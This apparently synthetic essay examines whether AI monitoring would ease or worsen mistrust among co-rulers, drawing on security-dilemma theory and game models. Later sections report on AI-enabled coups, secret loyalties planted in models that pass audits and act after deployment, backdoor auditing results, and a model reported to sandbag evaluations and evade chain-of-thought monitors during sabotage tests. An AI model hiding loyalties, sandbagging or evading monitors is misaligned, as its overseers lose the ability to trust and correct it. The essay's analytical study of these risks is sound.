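# Would AI surveillance of fellow rulers calm or inflame their suspicion of one another?

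## Why would rulers who share power fear one another?

Several people sometimes share supreme power in a state, as military juntas, the Roman triumvirates and the inner committees of ruling parties did, at least for a time. Such co-rulers can each do the others serious harm, so they have to take their colleagues into account as well as the people they govern.

Artificial intelligence (AI) could give a ruler police, military and cyber forces that carry out his orders with few or no human soldiers or officials in between. It could also let him collect and interpret almost everything his colleagues say, write and order, with or without their consent. Such monitoring might make co-rulers less afraid of one another, or it might reveal plans and weaknesses that tempt them to strike. Nobody has observed a regime like this, so the evidence comes from rival states, mathematical models of conflict,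 arms inspection, and leaders who spied on their own colleagues.

Suppose a state has three co-rulers, Adler, Brandt and Costa. Adler commands the armed forces, which consist mostly of drones and unmanned vehicles. Brandt commands the police, with their cameras and armed robots. Costa commands the units that can break into computer networks or shut them down, including the networks the other two depend on. Each could kill, jail or disarm either of the others. They have agreed not to move against one another, and for the moment we can assume that all three would be content to keep to that agreement.

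No outsider can enforce their agreement. When a business partner breaks a contract, the injured party can go to a court, whose rulings are backed by the police. Here, Brandt controls the police. The three could appoint a judge, but Adler or Costa would have to carry out any ruling against Brandt, and that would look very much like an attack. Human soldiers can act as a crude check in such a quarrel, because officers may refuse to fire on their commander's colleague. Systems that simply obey would remove that check.

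### Fear without an aggressor

Most of the theory about armed parties with no authority above them concerns states, and much of it goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but each will stay only if he thinks the others will.

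A hunter in the stag hunt may doubt that the others will cooperate even though they all want the same thing. Jervis suggested that another hunter might not understand the situation, might lose control of himself when he saw a rabbit, or might fear that some other member of the party was unreliable. That last possibility matters a good deal when there are three rulers. Adler may have no quarrel with Brandt, and know that Brandt has none with him, but still have reason to fear Brandt, because Brandt is afraid of Costa and might seize Adler's drones before Costa can disable them. Talking about these suspicions doesn't necessarily help, because a hunter who voices his makes the others more likely to expect him to defect, and so more likely to defect themselves.

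Jervis thought relations between states were harder than the stag hunt, for reasons that apply to co-rulers with little change. One reason is that even if everyone is satisfied today, minds change and new opportunities appear, and no leader can bind himself to his present wishes. Another is the security dilemma, in which what one side does to make itself safer makes the other side less safe. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), credit John Herz with introducing the concept in 1950.

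In private life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. But the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis saw no need to doubt this, because the problem lay in the consequences of British policy, whatever the British wanted. Similarly, Adler might station forty armed drones around his house just to feel safer at night. Those drones could also cross the city, so Brandt buys the police jammers, which would blind the drones guarding Adler.

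It is less obvious why this exchange should leave Adler worse off than he was at the start. Charles Glaser raised this objection to Jervis in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). A rival's response cancels what the first side gained from arming, but that only explains a return to the old level of safety. Something else has to change, and it may be the rival's beliefs, an idea Glaser took up from work by Andrew Kydd. If Brandt were certain that Adler felt threatened, he would learn nothing new about Adler's aims from the drones. If Brandt thinks Adler may already feel quite safe, the extra drones look a little like preparation for something, and Brandt trusts him less than before. This can happen even if Brandt is neither biased nor stupid, as long as he is unsure how frightened Adler is.

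The argument about navies probably understates, in one respect, the problem facing three people in one capital. Jervis thought that international life was less brutal than it might be because states, unlike people, are hard to destroy. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what an ambiguous move means. Adler could be killed in his sleep, so waiting is much riskier for him.

The number of rulers also matters. Jervis argues that the security dilemma has no solution when each side fears that many others will join any attack on it, and that a reasonable hope of allies is almost necessary for everyone to be safe at once. With three rulers, each fears that the other two will unite against him. If Adler became stronger than Brandt and Costa combined, Brandt could not also be stronger than Adler and Costa combined. So unless defence is much easier than attack, each ruler's safety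 from another depends on what the third would do. That can calm their fears, if Adler expects Costa to come to his aid, or make them much worse.

### Reassure him or stand firm?

So far we have assumed that all three rulers are peaceful at heart. If some may be ambitious, Adler has a different problem, because treating an ambitious colleague the way one should treat a frightened one is close to the worst choice.

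Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976; new edition 2017) contrasts the spiral model with deterrence. In the spiral model, two sides that want only safety come to see each other as aggressors. Each makes threats to prevent an attack, the threats frighten the other side into making its own, and the first side concludes that it was too mild. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a 2017 course on American foreign policy, also describes the opposite case, which it calls the "deterrence model" (Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"). One side makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, the other takes it for weakness and asks for more, and when the first side finally issues a serious warning, the other doesn't believe it. Conciliation is therefore the better policy in the spiral model, and firmness in the deterrence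 model.

Adler might have to decide whether to send his drones back to barracks. Withdrawing them may end the standoff if Brandt bought the jammers out of fear, but if Brandt is planning to take over, it leaves the road to Adler's house unguarded.

Leaders have misjudged whether a rival was acting from fear or aggression, with serious consequences. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) reports that American leaders then took the intervention as proof of unremitting hostility, since they could see no reason for China to be alarmed. People who know their own intentions are good easily assume that everyone else knows it too, and so they take an objection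 to their weapons as a sign of hostile intent. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. With the First World War in mind, they treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances when he was an aggressor.

Jervis thought that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about what the other side wants. Establishing Brandt's intentions would therefore largely settle the policy. According to the handout, it also matters whether the other side knows that it is an aggressor, because one that does will assume you know it too and will read any concession as weakness. Another condition is whether the concession adds to the other side's strength. Giving Brandt a new title concedes little, but giving him control of a drone base changes what he could take next, and perhaps what he wants.

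Conduct is a poor guide to motive. Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If behaviour alone could distinguish the two, states would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. In his 1988 essay, Jervis wrote that states seem to overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. But he also admitted that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, and know little about how accurately people on good terms perceive each other. His observation is therefore only a rough base rate for states, and an even less reliable one for three individuals.

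Spirals can also arise without any mistake. Van Evera's teaching note *Three Types of Spirals* separates conflicts that feed on false beliefs from those in which each side understands the other. In the second kind, a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbour and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Jervis described a similar situation, which he called a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up any chance of expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own demands for safety prevent that bargain. If Adler and Brandt can each feel safe only with the larger force, their sincerity won't help them. This seriously limits what any amount of monitoring could do, since it would show each ruler that the other was sincerely afraid but still dangerous.

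### How much mistrust can peace survive?

Adler will seldom be certain which kind of colleague he has, but he can estimate the probability that he faces an aggressor. A small game from a handbook chapter by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) shows how high that probability can go before peace fails. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* distinguishes the three terms in its title. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is a faulty view of what he has done, and misunderstanding is not knowing how he has interpreted one's own acts. The simplest game contains only mistrust, measured as the probability that the other player is an aggressor who will attack whatever one does.

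Adler and Brandt choose at the same moment, once, whether to stay peaceful or attack. An aggressor always attacks. A normal ruler cares about the outcome, and Adler, if he is normal, values the four possibilities like this:

| Adler's payoff | Brandt stays peaceful | Brandt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adler stays peaceful** | 1 | −l |
| **Adler attacks** | g | 0 |

Brandt's payoffs have the same form. The number g is the first-strike advantage, what Adler gets by attacking a colleague who has stayed peaceful. The number l is how much worse it is to be attacked while peaceful than while already fighting. This is a security dilemma between normal rulers because l is greater than 0 and g is less than 1. Since g is less than 1, a normal ruler would attack only out of fear. If he were sure his colleague would stay peaceful, he would leave him alone, even though an attack would succeed.

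Call Adler's mistrust of Brandt m. Suppose that a normal Brandt would stay peaceful. Then Adler faces peace with probability 1 − m and an attack with probability m, and his two options are worth:

- staying peaceful: (1 − m) × 1 + m × (−l)
- attacking: (1 − m) × g + m × 0

Peace is worth at least as much as attack when (1 − m)(1 − g) ≥ m × l. The left side is what Adler loses by attacking a man who meant him no harm, weighted by the chance that Brandt is such a man. The right side is what he loses by trusting an aggressor, weighted in the same way. Solving for m gives the highest mistrust at which Adler will keep the peace:

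m ≤ 1/(1 + l/(1 − g))

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, then l/(1 − g) is 2 and the limit on mistrust is one third. At that limit, staying peaceful is worth 2/3 − 1/3 and attacking is worth 2/3 × 0.5. Both equal 1/3, so Adler attacks if mistrust rises any higher.

Suppose g rises to 0.8 while l stays the same, perhaps because a new generation of drones can disable the whole police force before it responds. The ratio becomes 1/0.2, or 5, and the limit falls to one sixth. Adler's opinion of Brandt may not have changed since last week, but if he gave Brandt a one in four chance of being an aggressor, that estimate is no longer compatible with peace, as it was then.

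A larger l also lowers the limit. With g back at 0.5, raising l from 1 to 4 lowers the limit from one third to one ninth. Although people are easy to kill, l may be small for co-rulers, because the game measures every outcome against open conflict, which counts as 0. If Adler would die in any fight with Brandt, ready or not, he loses little more by being caught off guard. l is larger if he could survive an attack only when prepared. Peace can also become more valuable. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, and peace becomes worth twice as much relative to open conflict while the other outcomes keep their old values, both g and l halve because the game always counts peace as 1. The limit then rises from one third to three fifths.

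The argument holds whether or not the mistrust is justified. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that m can be either the true probability that a player is an aggressor or the probability his opponent assigns to it, for whatever reason. Some of those reasons are historical. One study they review finds that general trust is lower today among African ethnic groups that were heavily raided during the slave trade. A ruling committee is a very different setting, but a ruler who remembers a purge will presumably trust his colleagues less.

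Peace also requires more than one trusting ruler. With g still at 0.5 and l at 1, the limit is one third. Brandt might be completely certain that Adler is no aggressor, while Adler's mistrust of Brandt is 0.4, which is above the limit. Even if Brandt would stay peaceful unless he were an aggressor, peace is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to Adler and attack is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so Adler attacks. The game assumes that both levels of mistrust are common knowledge, so Brandt can see the attack coming. He fights too, because he gets 0 if he fights and −1 if he waits peacefully. This can happen even if neither man is an aggressor.

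Low mistrust on both sides doesn't guarantee peace either. If each man expects the other to attack, attacking is the best reply for both, however little they suspect each other of being aggressors. Mutual conflict is therefore always a possible outcome in this version of the game, and peace also becomes possible when mistrust is below the limit.

Power-sharing can break down in more ways with three rulers than with two. Adler, Brandt and Costa form three pairs, and each member of a pair mistrusts the other to his own degree, so there are six levels of mistrust. If the pairs played their games separately, a fight would start if any one of the six exceeded the limit. The two-player game also leaves out coalitions, such as Brandt and Costa acting together against Adler.

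The model also simplifies people by making every player either normal or hopeless. Jervis thought that few states are wholly satisfied and that almost all will try to improve their position when doing so takes very little sacrifice or risk. Co-rulers are unlikely to fit the two types any better. Jervis's aggressor is someone willing to run serious risks for a change, and that willingness is a matter of degree. Adler and Brandt also play only once, while real colleagues meet every week and can misread each other repeatedly. The one third and the one sixth are therefore illustrations of a mechanism, not estimates for any actual regime.

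Monitoring could change both Adler's mistrust and the values of g and l. If Adler can follow what Brandt says and orders, his mistrust may fall or rise, depending on what he finds and whether he believes it. But the same access may show him where Brandt sleeps and which police units are slow to respond, which would change g. If Brandt can watch Adler in return, l may change too. Suppose that monitoring lowers Adler's mistrust from 0.4 to 0.25. With g at 0.5 and l at 1, that would make peace possible again. But if what he has learned also raises g to 0.8, the limit drops to one sixth, and Adler attacks even though he trusts Brandt more than before. An assessment of any scheme for watching fellow rulers therefore has to consider its effect on g and l as well as on mistrust.

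## What could AI let one ruler see of another?

To judge how far he can trust Brandt, Adler would want to know what Brandt says and writes, what he orders his AI systems to do, how he trained them, where his forces are, and what he means to do with them. AI helps much more with some of these than with others, and probably least with the last.

### Messages and records

Secret police have long opened letters and tapped telephones, but somebody had to read the letters and listen to the tapes. A language model can do that reading. It could read everything Brandt's office wrote this year and compare it with bank transfers, travel records and camera footage, a job human clerks could do for only a few targets. Brandt can still hide a good deal by talking in a garden without microphones, agreeing on code phrases in advance, or keeping his thoughts to himself.

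China has tried a system of this kind on its own officials. Stephen Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, a 2019 South China Morning Post report, describes "Zero Trust", which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. The system had access to more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped officials' social ties, calculated the chance that a new car or a jump in savings came from corruption, and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set threshold. By 2019 it had caught 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Some officials might supply false data, but the system could compare sources and use satellite images to check what had happened to the money for a village road.

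One researcher told Chen that the system was right in most cases but not very good at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so a human had to work closely with it. Officials also resisted it. To avoid provoking the most powerful bureaucrats, its designers limited the trial to 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country, in fairly poor places far from the centres of power. Several local governments switched it off anyway, and the researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

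The party has continued to use AI to look for corruption. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a 2025 commentary from a research school in Singapore, describes a case in which the language model DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network running through 20 shell companies, a task that would have taken three months by hand. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. Yang's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) reports that the party's discipline commission was again promoting such tools a year later.

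In all these cases superiors were watching subordinates. A party inspector told Chen that no officials had been willing to provide the data, but they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Adler can't put that kind of pressure on Brandt without risking the fight he wants to avoid, so he would need either Brandt's agreement or a way to steal the data. The Chinese cases are fair evidence that AI can find irregularities in the affairs of people who have to submit to it, but much weaker evidence about equals. If county governments could get rid of Zero Trust, a co-ruler with his own police force presumably could too. Corruption is also easier to trace than a plot, because the money has to go somewhere, while a plan to arrest Adler might exist only in a few sentences.

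### A thousand false alarms

Suppose Adler's system reads a million messages from Brandt's staff, ten of which concern a real plot. The system is a very good detector: it recognises 90 per cent of the messages about a plot and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It would flag nine of the ten real messages and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of Adler's alarms would be true.

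If Brandt is innocent, the same system still produces about 1,000 alarms. That number would vary by chance by thirty or so from one batch of a million messages to the next, so Adler couldn't detect a plot from the nine extra alarms it would add. Either way, he would see a thick file of suspicious messages. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

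Adler can check the alarms with a second test, but it will probably make some of the same mistakes as the first. A police exercise that involves surrounding his house looks alarming to the first test and will probably look alarming to the second. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about eight true alarms and one false one, which is a list Adler could use. If it confirms even a tenth of the false alarms, he will have about 100 false ones along with the eight true ones.

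The calculation treats every message separately, which slightly understates what AI could do. Plotters write to one another, so a system that maps relationships, as Zero Trust did, could look for clusters of suspicious messages. That should help, but the false alarms will cluster too, because the senior officers around Brandt talk about weapons, arrests and Adler's guards as part of their normal work.

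Investigators in China can also check doubtful alarms in a way that Adler can't. An official who still used Zero Trust told Chen that his agency treated the system's results only as a reference, and that people checked them and made the final decision. A superior could phone the person under suspicion. If Adler is watching in secret, a call to Brandt would reveal the surveillance, and if Brandt is plotting, the call would warn him.

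### Orders to machines

A ruler who wants to overthrow his colleagues has usually needed other people's help. He has to sound out officers, make promises and agree on a time, and anyone he approaches may talk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators today rely on others to stay in power, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that need. If Brandt's police are robots that obey him, he has nobody to recruit, so there are no recruiting conversations for a spy to intercept.

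But machines can leave much fuller records than people do. Brandt might have given a human commander only a nod in a corridor, but an AI system can store every instruction it receives and every action it takes. Such logging is already practical on a large scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring the full course of the model's work inside the company, including its written reasoning. For outside customers, OpenAI monitors all work in which the model uses tools, which takes a significant amount of computing.

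Adler would therefore learn more from a complete log of Brandt's orders than from most spies, provided that Brandt hasn't falsified it. But he may learn of an order too late. A conspiracy among officers takes weeks, and someone can uncover it at any point in that time, whereas machines that are already armed and in place could carry out an order seconds after Brandt gives it. The order may also be vague. If Brandt tells his system to keep the capital safe tonight, the order will look harmless in the log, but whether it is harmless depends on how the system interprets it.

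### Whom does the system serve?

How the system handles a vague order depends partly on whom it is loyal to. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of loyalty that could help someone seize power. A system with a singular loyalty serves one person, or a very small group, above the law and everyone else. This can be open, as when a head of state demands that military robots put his orders first. A system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve its official principals, the people or institutions it is supposed to obey.

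Suppose the three rulers agree that no police robot may ever act against any of them. Adler gets the full log, and every month he sends the robots a test order to arrest Costa, which they refuse. If Brandt has given the robots an open singular loyalty to himself, Adler can find it in their written instructions, or see it when they obey Brandt instead of the rule. If the loyalty is secret, the robots may refuse every test order for years and still arrest Adler when Brandt needs them to, even though the log is complete and accurate throughout. Forethought gives a similar example, in which military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after deployment.

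Brandt may not know about the loyalty. If the robots secretly serve Costa, Brandt can be entirely honest with Adler and still command a force that will attack him. Allegiance can also be unclear when no one has hidden it. Forethought imagines robots that have to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 position paper, describes a real case from July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If Adler found the police system favouring Brandt in this way, he could easily think it was deliberate even if it was an accident.

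Such loyalties remain limited for now. In *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden changes to AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone across many settings, but might gain these abilities in the near future. They considered simpler hidden behaviours, triggered by a particular cue, already feasible.

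Researchers have started to measure how well auditors can find such behaviours. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small and medium-sized models a hidden loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations designed to bring it out, and hardly ever otherwise. They then questioned the models in several standard ways without looking inside them. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served found nothing, even when they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty would appear. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts on any one model.

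Adler would be better placed than most of those auditors, because if a police robot has a secret master, it is probably Brandt or Costa. He still has to guess when the loyalty would show itself, and he could miss a real loyalty or see one that isn't there. Lamerton and Roger also ran automated audits in which the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model, before anyone had altered it, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, so an auditor who pushes hard enough can apparently make a model seem to have a secret loyalty when it has none. The percentages are rough, because each model had only 20 conversations.

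Auditors did somewhat better in a larger set of tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models, trained the models not to confess, and set an AI investigator to work on them. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. In their summary, Sheshadri and colleagues list secret loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary questioning often fails to reveal. However, only seven of the 13 AuditBench models screened in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) clearly displayed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Some audits may therefore have failed because the behaviour was weakly planted.

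Even a successful audit may not reveal what Adler most needs to know, which is the exact trigger of a hidden behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor questioned models that had learned from the AuditBench models' answers. The questioning revealed the topic of a hidden behaviour more reliably than its exact trigger. Adler might learn that the police system has some hidden behaviour concerning Brandt without learning what would set it off.

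Looking inside a model may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compared ways to detect lies by language models and found that access to a model's internal activity improved detection more than extra data or computing power did. With that access and 3,000 example conversations, a detector for one widely used model would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer 98% of the time. In the AuditBench tests, however, tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best questioning methods and helped mainly with models that were easier to audit.

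The two results are probably compatible, because the tasks differ. The lie detector had learned from labelled examples and scored well on the same kind of lie. The AuditBench investigator had to find a behaviour that nobody had described to it. Adler's position is closer to the investigator's, because he has no known lies by Brandt's police system to learn from. He might do better if he could compare the system with an earlier version. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an auditor with both versions of a model correctly reported 56 of 108 planted changes. But Brandt would have to hand over both versions, and anyone who can examine a police system that closely may also learn how to defeat it.

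Adler could examine the training material instead of the finished system. Lamerton and Roger asked another model to rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of tampering. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. At one in sixteen it was three of five, and at one in thirty-two it was one of three. These counts are tiny, but we would expect the decline, because a larger share of alarms are false when plots are rarer. Lamerton and Roger count the method as a success, since even one correct alarm can start an investigation. They also warn that better attacks may use training material that looks harmless.

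A ruler might also discover tampering from records of an AI's training. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that an outsider who plants a loyalty must gain access to the training process, and leaves traces in logs, data or the history of changes. Those traces would help Brandt discover that Costa had tampered with the police robots. They would help Adler much less if Brandt did the tampering himself, because Brandt owns the process and keeps its records.

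### Reading a machine's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Earlier forms of surveillance offered nothing similar, since even a soldier's diary rarely records why he obeyed each order. If the police system wrote "Brandt wants Adler gone, so I will leave the east gate unguarded", Adler would need little further auditing to discover the plot.

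OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this source had become less dependable. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The decrease in monitorability was "substantial", according to the fuller technical document quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

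The same overview also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and stressed that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

That qualification reassures a company more than it would reassure Adler, because a company doesn't normally ask its own model to deceive it. Brandt might well tell his police system to keep its reasoning free of anything that would alarm Adler, so Adler should expect something fairly close to the artificial condition in OpenAI's tests. Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of a design called the looped Transformer alarmed several safety experts, who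 feared mainly that other companies would copy and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

### Forces and intentions

Adler should find it easier to track Brandt's forces than to find out whom they serve. Chen's report mentions a cloud system in Guizhou province that tracks the movements of every policeman, with a live status report. Robots and drones are even easier to track, because they usually need location data to work. Adler can also check much of what he receives against his own cameras and satellites.

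Adler can learn less from the position of his rivals' forces than he once could. An army that had to load its trucks and drive into the capital gave some warning. Brandt's robots may already be standing at Adler's gate as part of their normal duties, and a new instruction can turn them from guards into attackers without moving them. Costa's force is made up of programs, which hardly have a position at all. Satellites cannot photograph them, and they may have been in Adler's networks for months.

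Intentions are even harder to see. In 2022 a research centre in Hefei announced a device that it said could determine party members' loyalty. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* reports that the device relied on facial scans and a polygraph, and that the centre later deleted its social media post. A promotional video is very weak evidence that such a device works. Lie detectors that use a language model's internal activity can't be applied to Brandt, because Adler can't record Brandt's brain activity in the same way.

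Brandt may also have no settled intention for Adler to find. Adler could have a record of every word Brandt spoke for a year and find no mention of an attack, which could mean that Brandt was content, careful, or undecided. Even a written plan would not by itself show that Brandt wanted to carry it out.

AI could still give Adler a new kind of evidence about Brandt's thinking, a record of the questions Brandt asks it. Forethought expects that leaders may rely on AI for strategic advice, and a ruler who does so might ask it things he would never have asked a human adviser. Adler might read that Brandt asked on Monday whether Adler was planning to disarm him, and on Tuesday what would happen if the police moved first. Few spies have come that close to a ruler's private deliberation, but a frightened man and an ambitious one could both have asked those questions. And once Brandt suspects that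 Adler is reading his questions, he will either stop asking them or start asking ones he wants Adler to see.

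## When would knowing more about a fellow ruler reduce fear?

Rulers fear one another partly because they can't check ordinary facts. A good record can settle some of these, even if Adler never finds out what Brandt really wants. Suppose Adler also runs the factories that build robots for all three rulers, and has promised half of each year's output to Brandt and Costa. This year they receive nothing. Adler tells them the computer chips never arrived. That may be true, or he may have kept the robots for himself.

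If the chips fail to arrive one year in four, an honest Adler will deliver nothing in those years. Suppose Brandt initially thought there was a one in five chance that Adler was hoarding, and that a hoarder would never deliver anything. The probability that Adler is hoarding and delivers nothing is then 0.2. The probability that he is honest and delivers nothing is 0.8 × 0.25, which is also 0.2. After a year with no delivery, the two explanations are equally likely, so Brandt's suspicion that Adler is hoarding rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If he thinks only an aggressor would hoard, this is above the limit of one third in the earlier example.

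AI monitoring could help a good deal here. Brandt's system could compare Adler's story with customs records, the factories' electricity use and satellite pictures of their loading bays. If everything fits, Brandt's suspicion drops almost to zero, and if the factories ran at full power all year, it rises almost to certainty. Before he looks, though, he should expect either result half the time, so on average he will be as suspicious afterwards as before. No unbiased observer can expect to be reassured on average. But the records can direct Brandt's suspicion at the right man, so that he doesn't attack an honest colleague over a shortage of chips.

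### A bad year or a broken promise

Brandt may feel that he can't wait for proof. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modelled a dictator who can use his position to gain power at the expense of his ruling coalition, which tries to deter him by threatening a coup. He makes these gains covertly and his allies see only imperfect signs of them, so they may strike at a dictator who has taken nothing or overlook one who has taken a lot. If they wait until they are sure, the regime may already have changed from what Svolik calls a "contested" dictatorship, in which they can still threaten the ruler, to an "established" one, in which he is too strong for that. Better information would make it safer for them to wait.

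The case of the missing robots is closer to a later model by Carles Boix and Milan Svolik. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, a 2009 working paper revised for publication in 2013, they asked why dictators set up councils, parties and legislatures that might constrain them. The ruler in their model is too weak to govern alone, so he recruits allies and promises them a share of what the regime takes in. There is something to share only in good years, and only the ruler knows whether a year was good. If he pays nothing, his allies can't tell whether he is unlucky, lying about the size of the takings, or refusing to pay.

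The allies can't appeal to a higher authority, so they can punish the ruler only by rebelling in favour of a challenger. To keep him honest, they have to threaten this whenever he fails to pay, even if he truthfully says it was a bad year. Suppose one year in four is bad, the allies rebel each time, and a rebellion succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A ruler who never cheats then has a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown in any given year (0.25 × 0.4), and about a 65 per cent chance over ten years.

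This danger also makes him more likely to cheat. Suppose a good year brings in 1, he owes the allies half, and he values next year's income at 80 per cent of this year's. If he claims that a good year was bad, he gains 0.5 at once but runs a 40 per cent chance of losing his future in office. That future is worth only about 1.07 to him now, because a bad year may well end it eventually anyway. His expected loss is 40 per cent of 1.07, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 he gains, so he cheats.

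Now suppose that a council of allies reviews the accounts every year. The allies no longer rebel in bad years, because they can see that the years were bad. The ruler's future becomes worth 1.5, so a 40 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.6. That is more than he would gain by cheating, so he keeps his promise. He is less willing to risk his position because the council has made it worth more, not because it has improved his character or made the punishment harsher.

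The same holds for other numbers. Let a be the allies' share of a good year's takings, q the chance of a good year, p the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and d the value to the ruler of next year's income relative to this year's. He keeps his promise if:

- the allies can't check the accounts: d ≥ a/(a + p(q − a))
- the allies can check them: d ≥ a/(a + pq(1 − a))

With the numbers above, the ruler must value next year's income at no less than 83 per cent of this year's in the first case and 77 per cent in the second. The second condition is always easier to meet as long as some years are bad, because q(1 − a) is then larger than q − a.

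The rules need to be known as well as the accounts. Boix and Svolik assume that the allies can see when the ruler breaks the rules. If Adler has agreed to present the factory accounts on the first Monday of every month and then cancels a meeting, Brandt knows that Adler has broken the agreement before he sees any figures. Secret monitoring would give Brandt the figures without that signal. It would also do much less to keep Adler honest than open monitoring, which works by letting Adler know that he won't be killed over a real shortage of chips. If Brandt reads the factory records secretly, he may stop suspecting Adler while Adler still fears him.

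Boix and Svolik's model differs from the three rulers' situation in important ways. It has a single ruler and many allies who can each do little alone, although they note that the results also hold for a limited number of allies. It also assumes that the council reveals the accounts completely, and that the ruler hides only income. A factory's output is quite similar to income, because machines can count it, but much of what Brandt would like to know about Adler is not like income.

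### Dictators with legislatures

Boix and Svolik tested their argument on dictatorships from 1950 to the end of the 1990s. They used the presence of an independently elected legislature as a proxy for all institutions that might make rulers and their allies share information. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for 8.47 years on average, compared with 6.06 years for leaders without one. Leaders without a legislature were about three times as likely to be removed by coups and revolts and about half as likely to leave office through natural causes.

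Those differences could come from something else, such as poverty, so Boix and Svolik also estimated the risk of a coup, a revolt or a natural death over a leader's time in office while holding other factors constant. For an otherwise typical dictatorship, having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth. The result held when they changed the statistical form of the risk or dropped control variables that shrank the sample. Legislatures also seemed to reduce revolts, but the analyses included only 17 and 26 revolts.

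An eightfold reduction is large, but something other than information could have caused it. The evidence is weakest for the prediction that would best separate Boix and Svolik's explanation from others, which is that in bad years allies without a council will rebel and allies with one will hold back. Recessions did make coups and revolts more likely in the data, and legislatures seemed to soften that effect, but Boix and Svolik describe these results as being on the margins of statistical significance.

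One alternative explanation is that secure rulers can safely keep a legislature. Boix and Svolik found that dictators who had come to power in a coup or a civil war tended to destroy legislatures, and such men may well face more coups with or without one. In *Institutions as Signals*, Timoneda (2020) argues instead that a weak dictator brings more people into his coalition, which dilutes the power of any plotters. He then creates visible institutions to show how much support he has, so plotters expect to lose and hold back.

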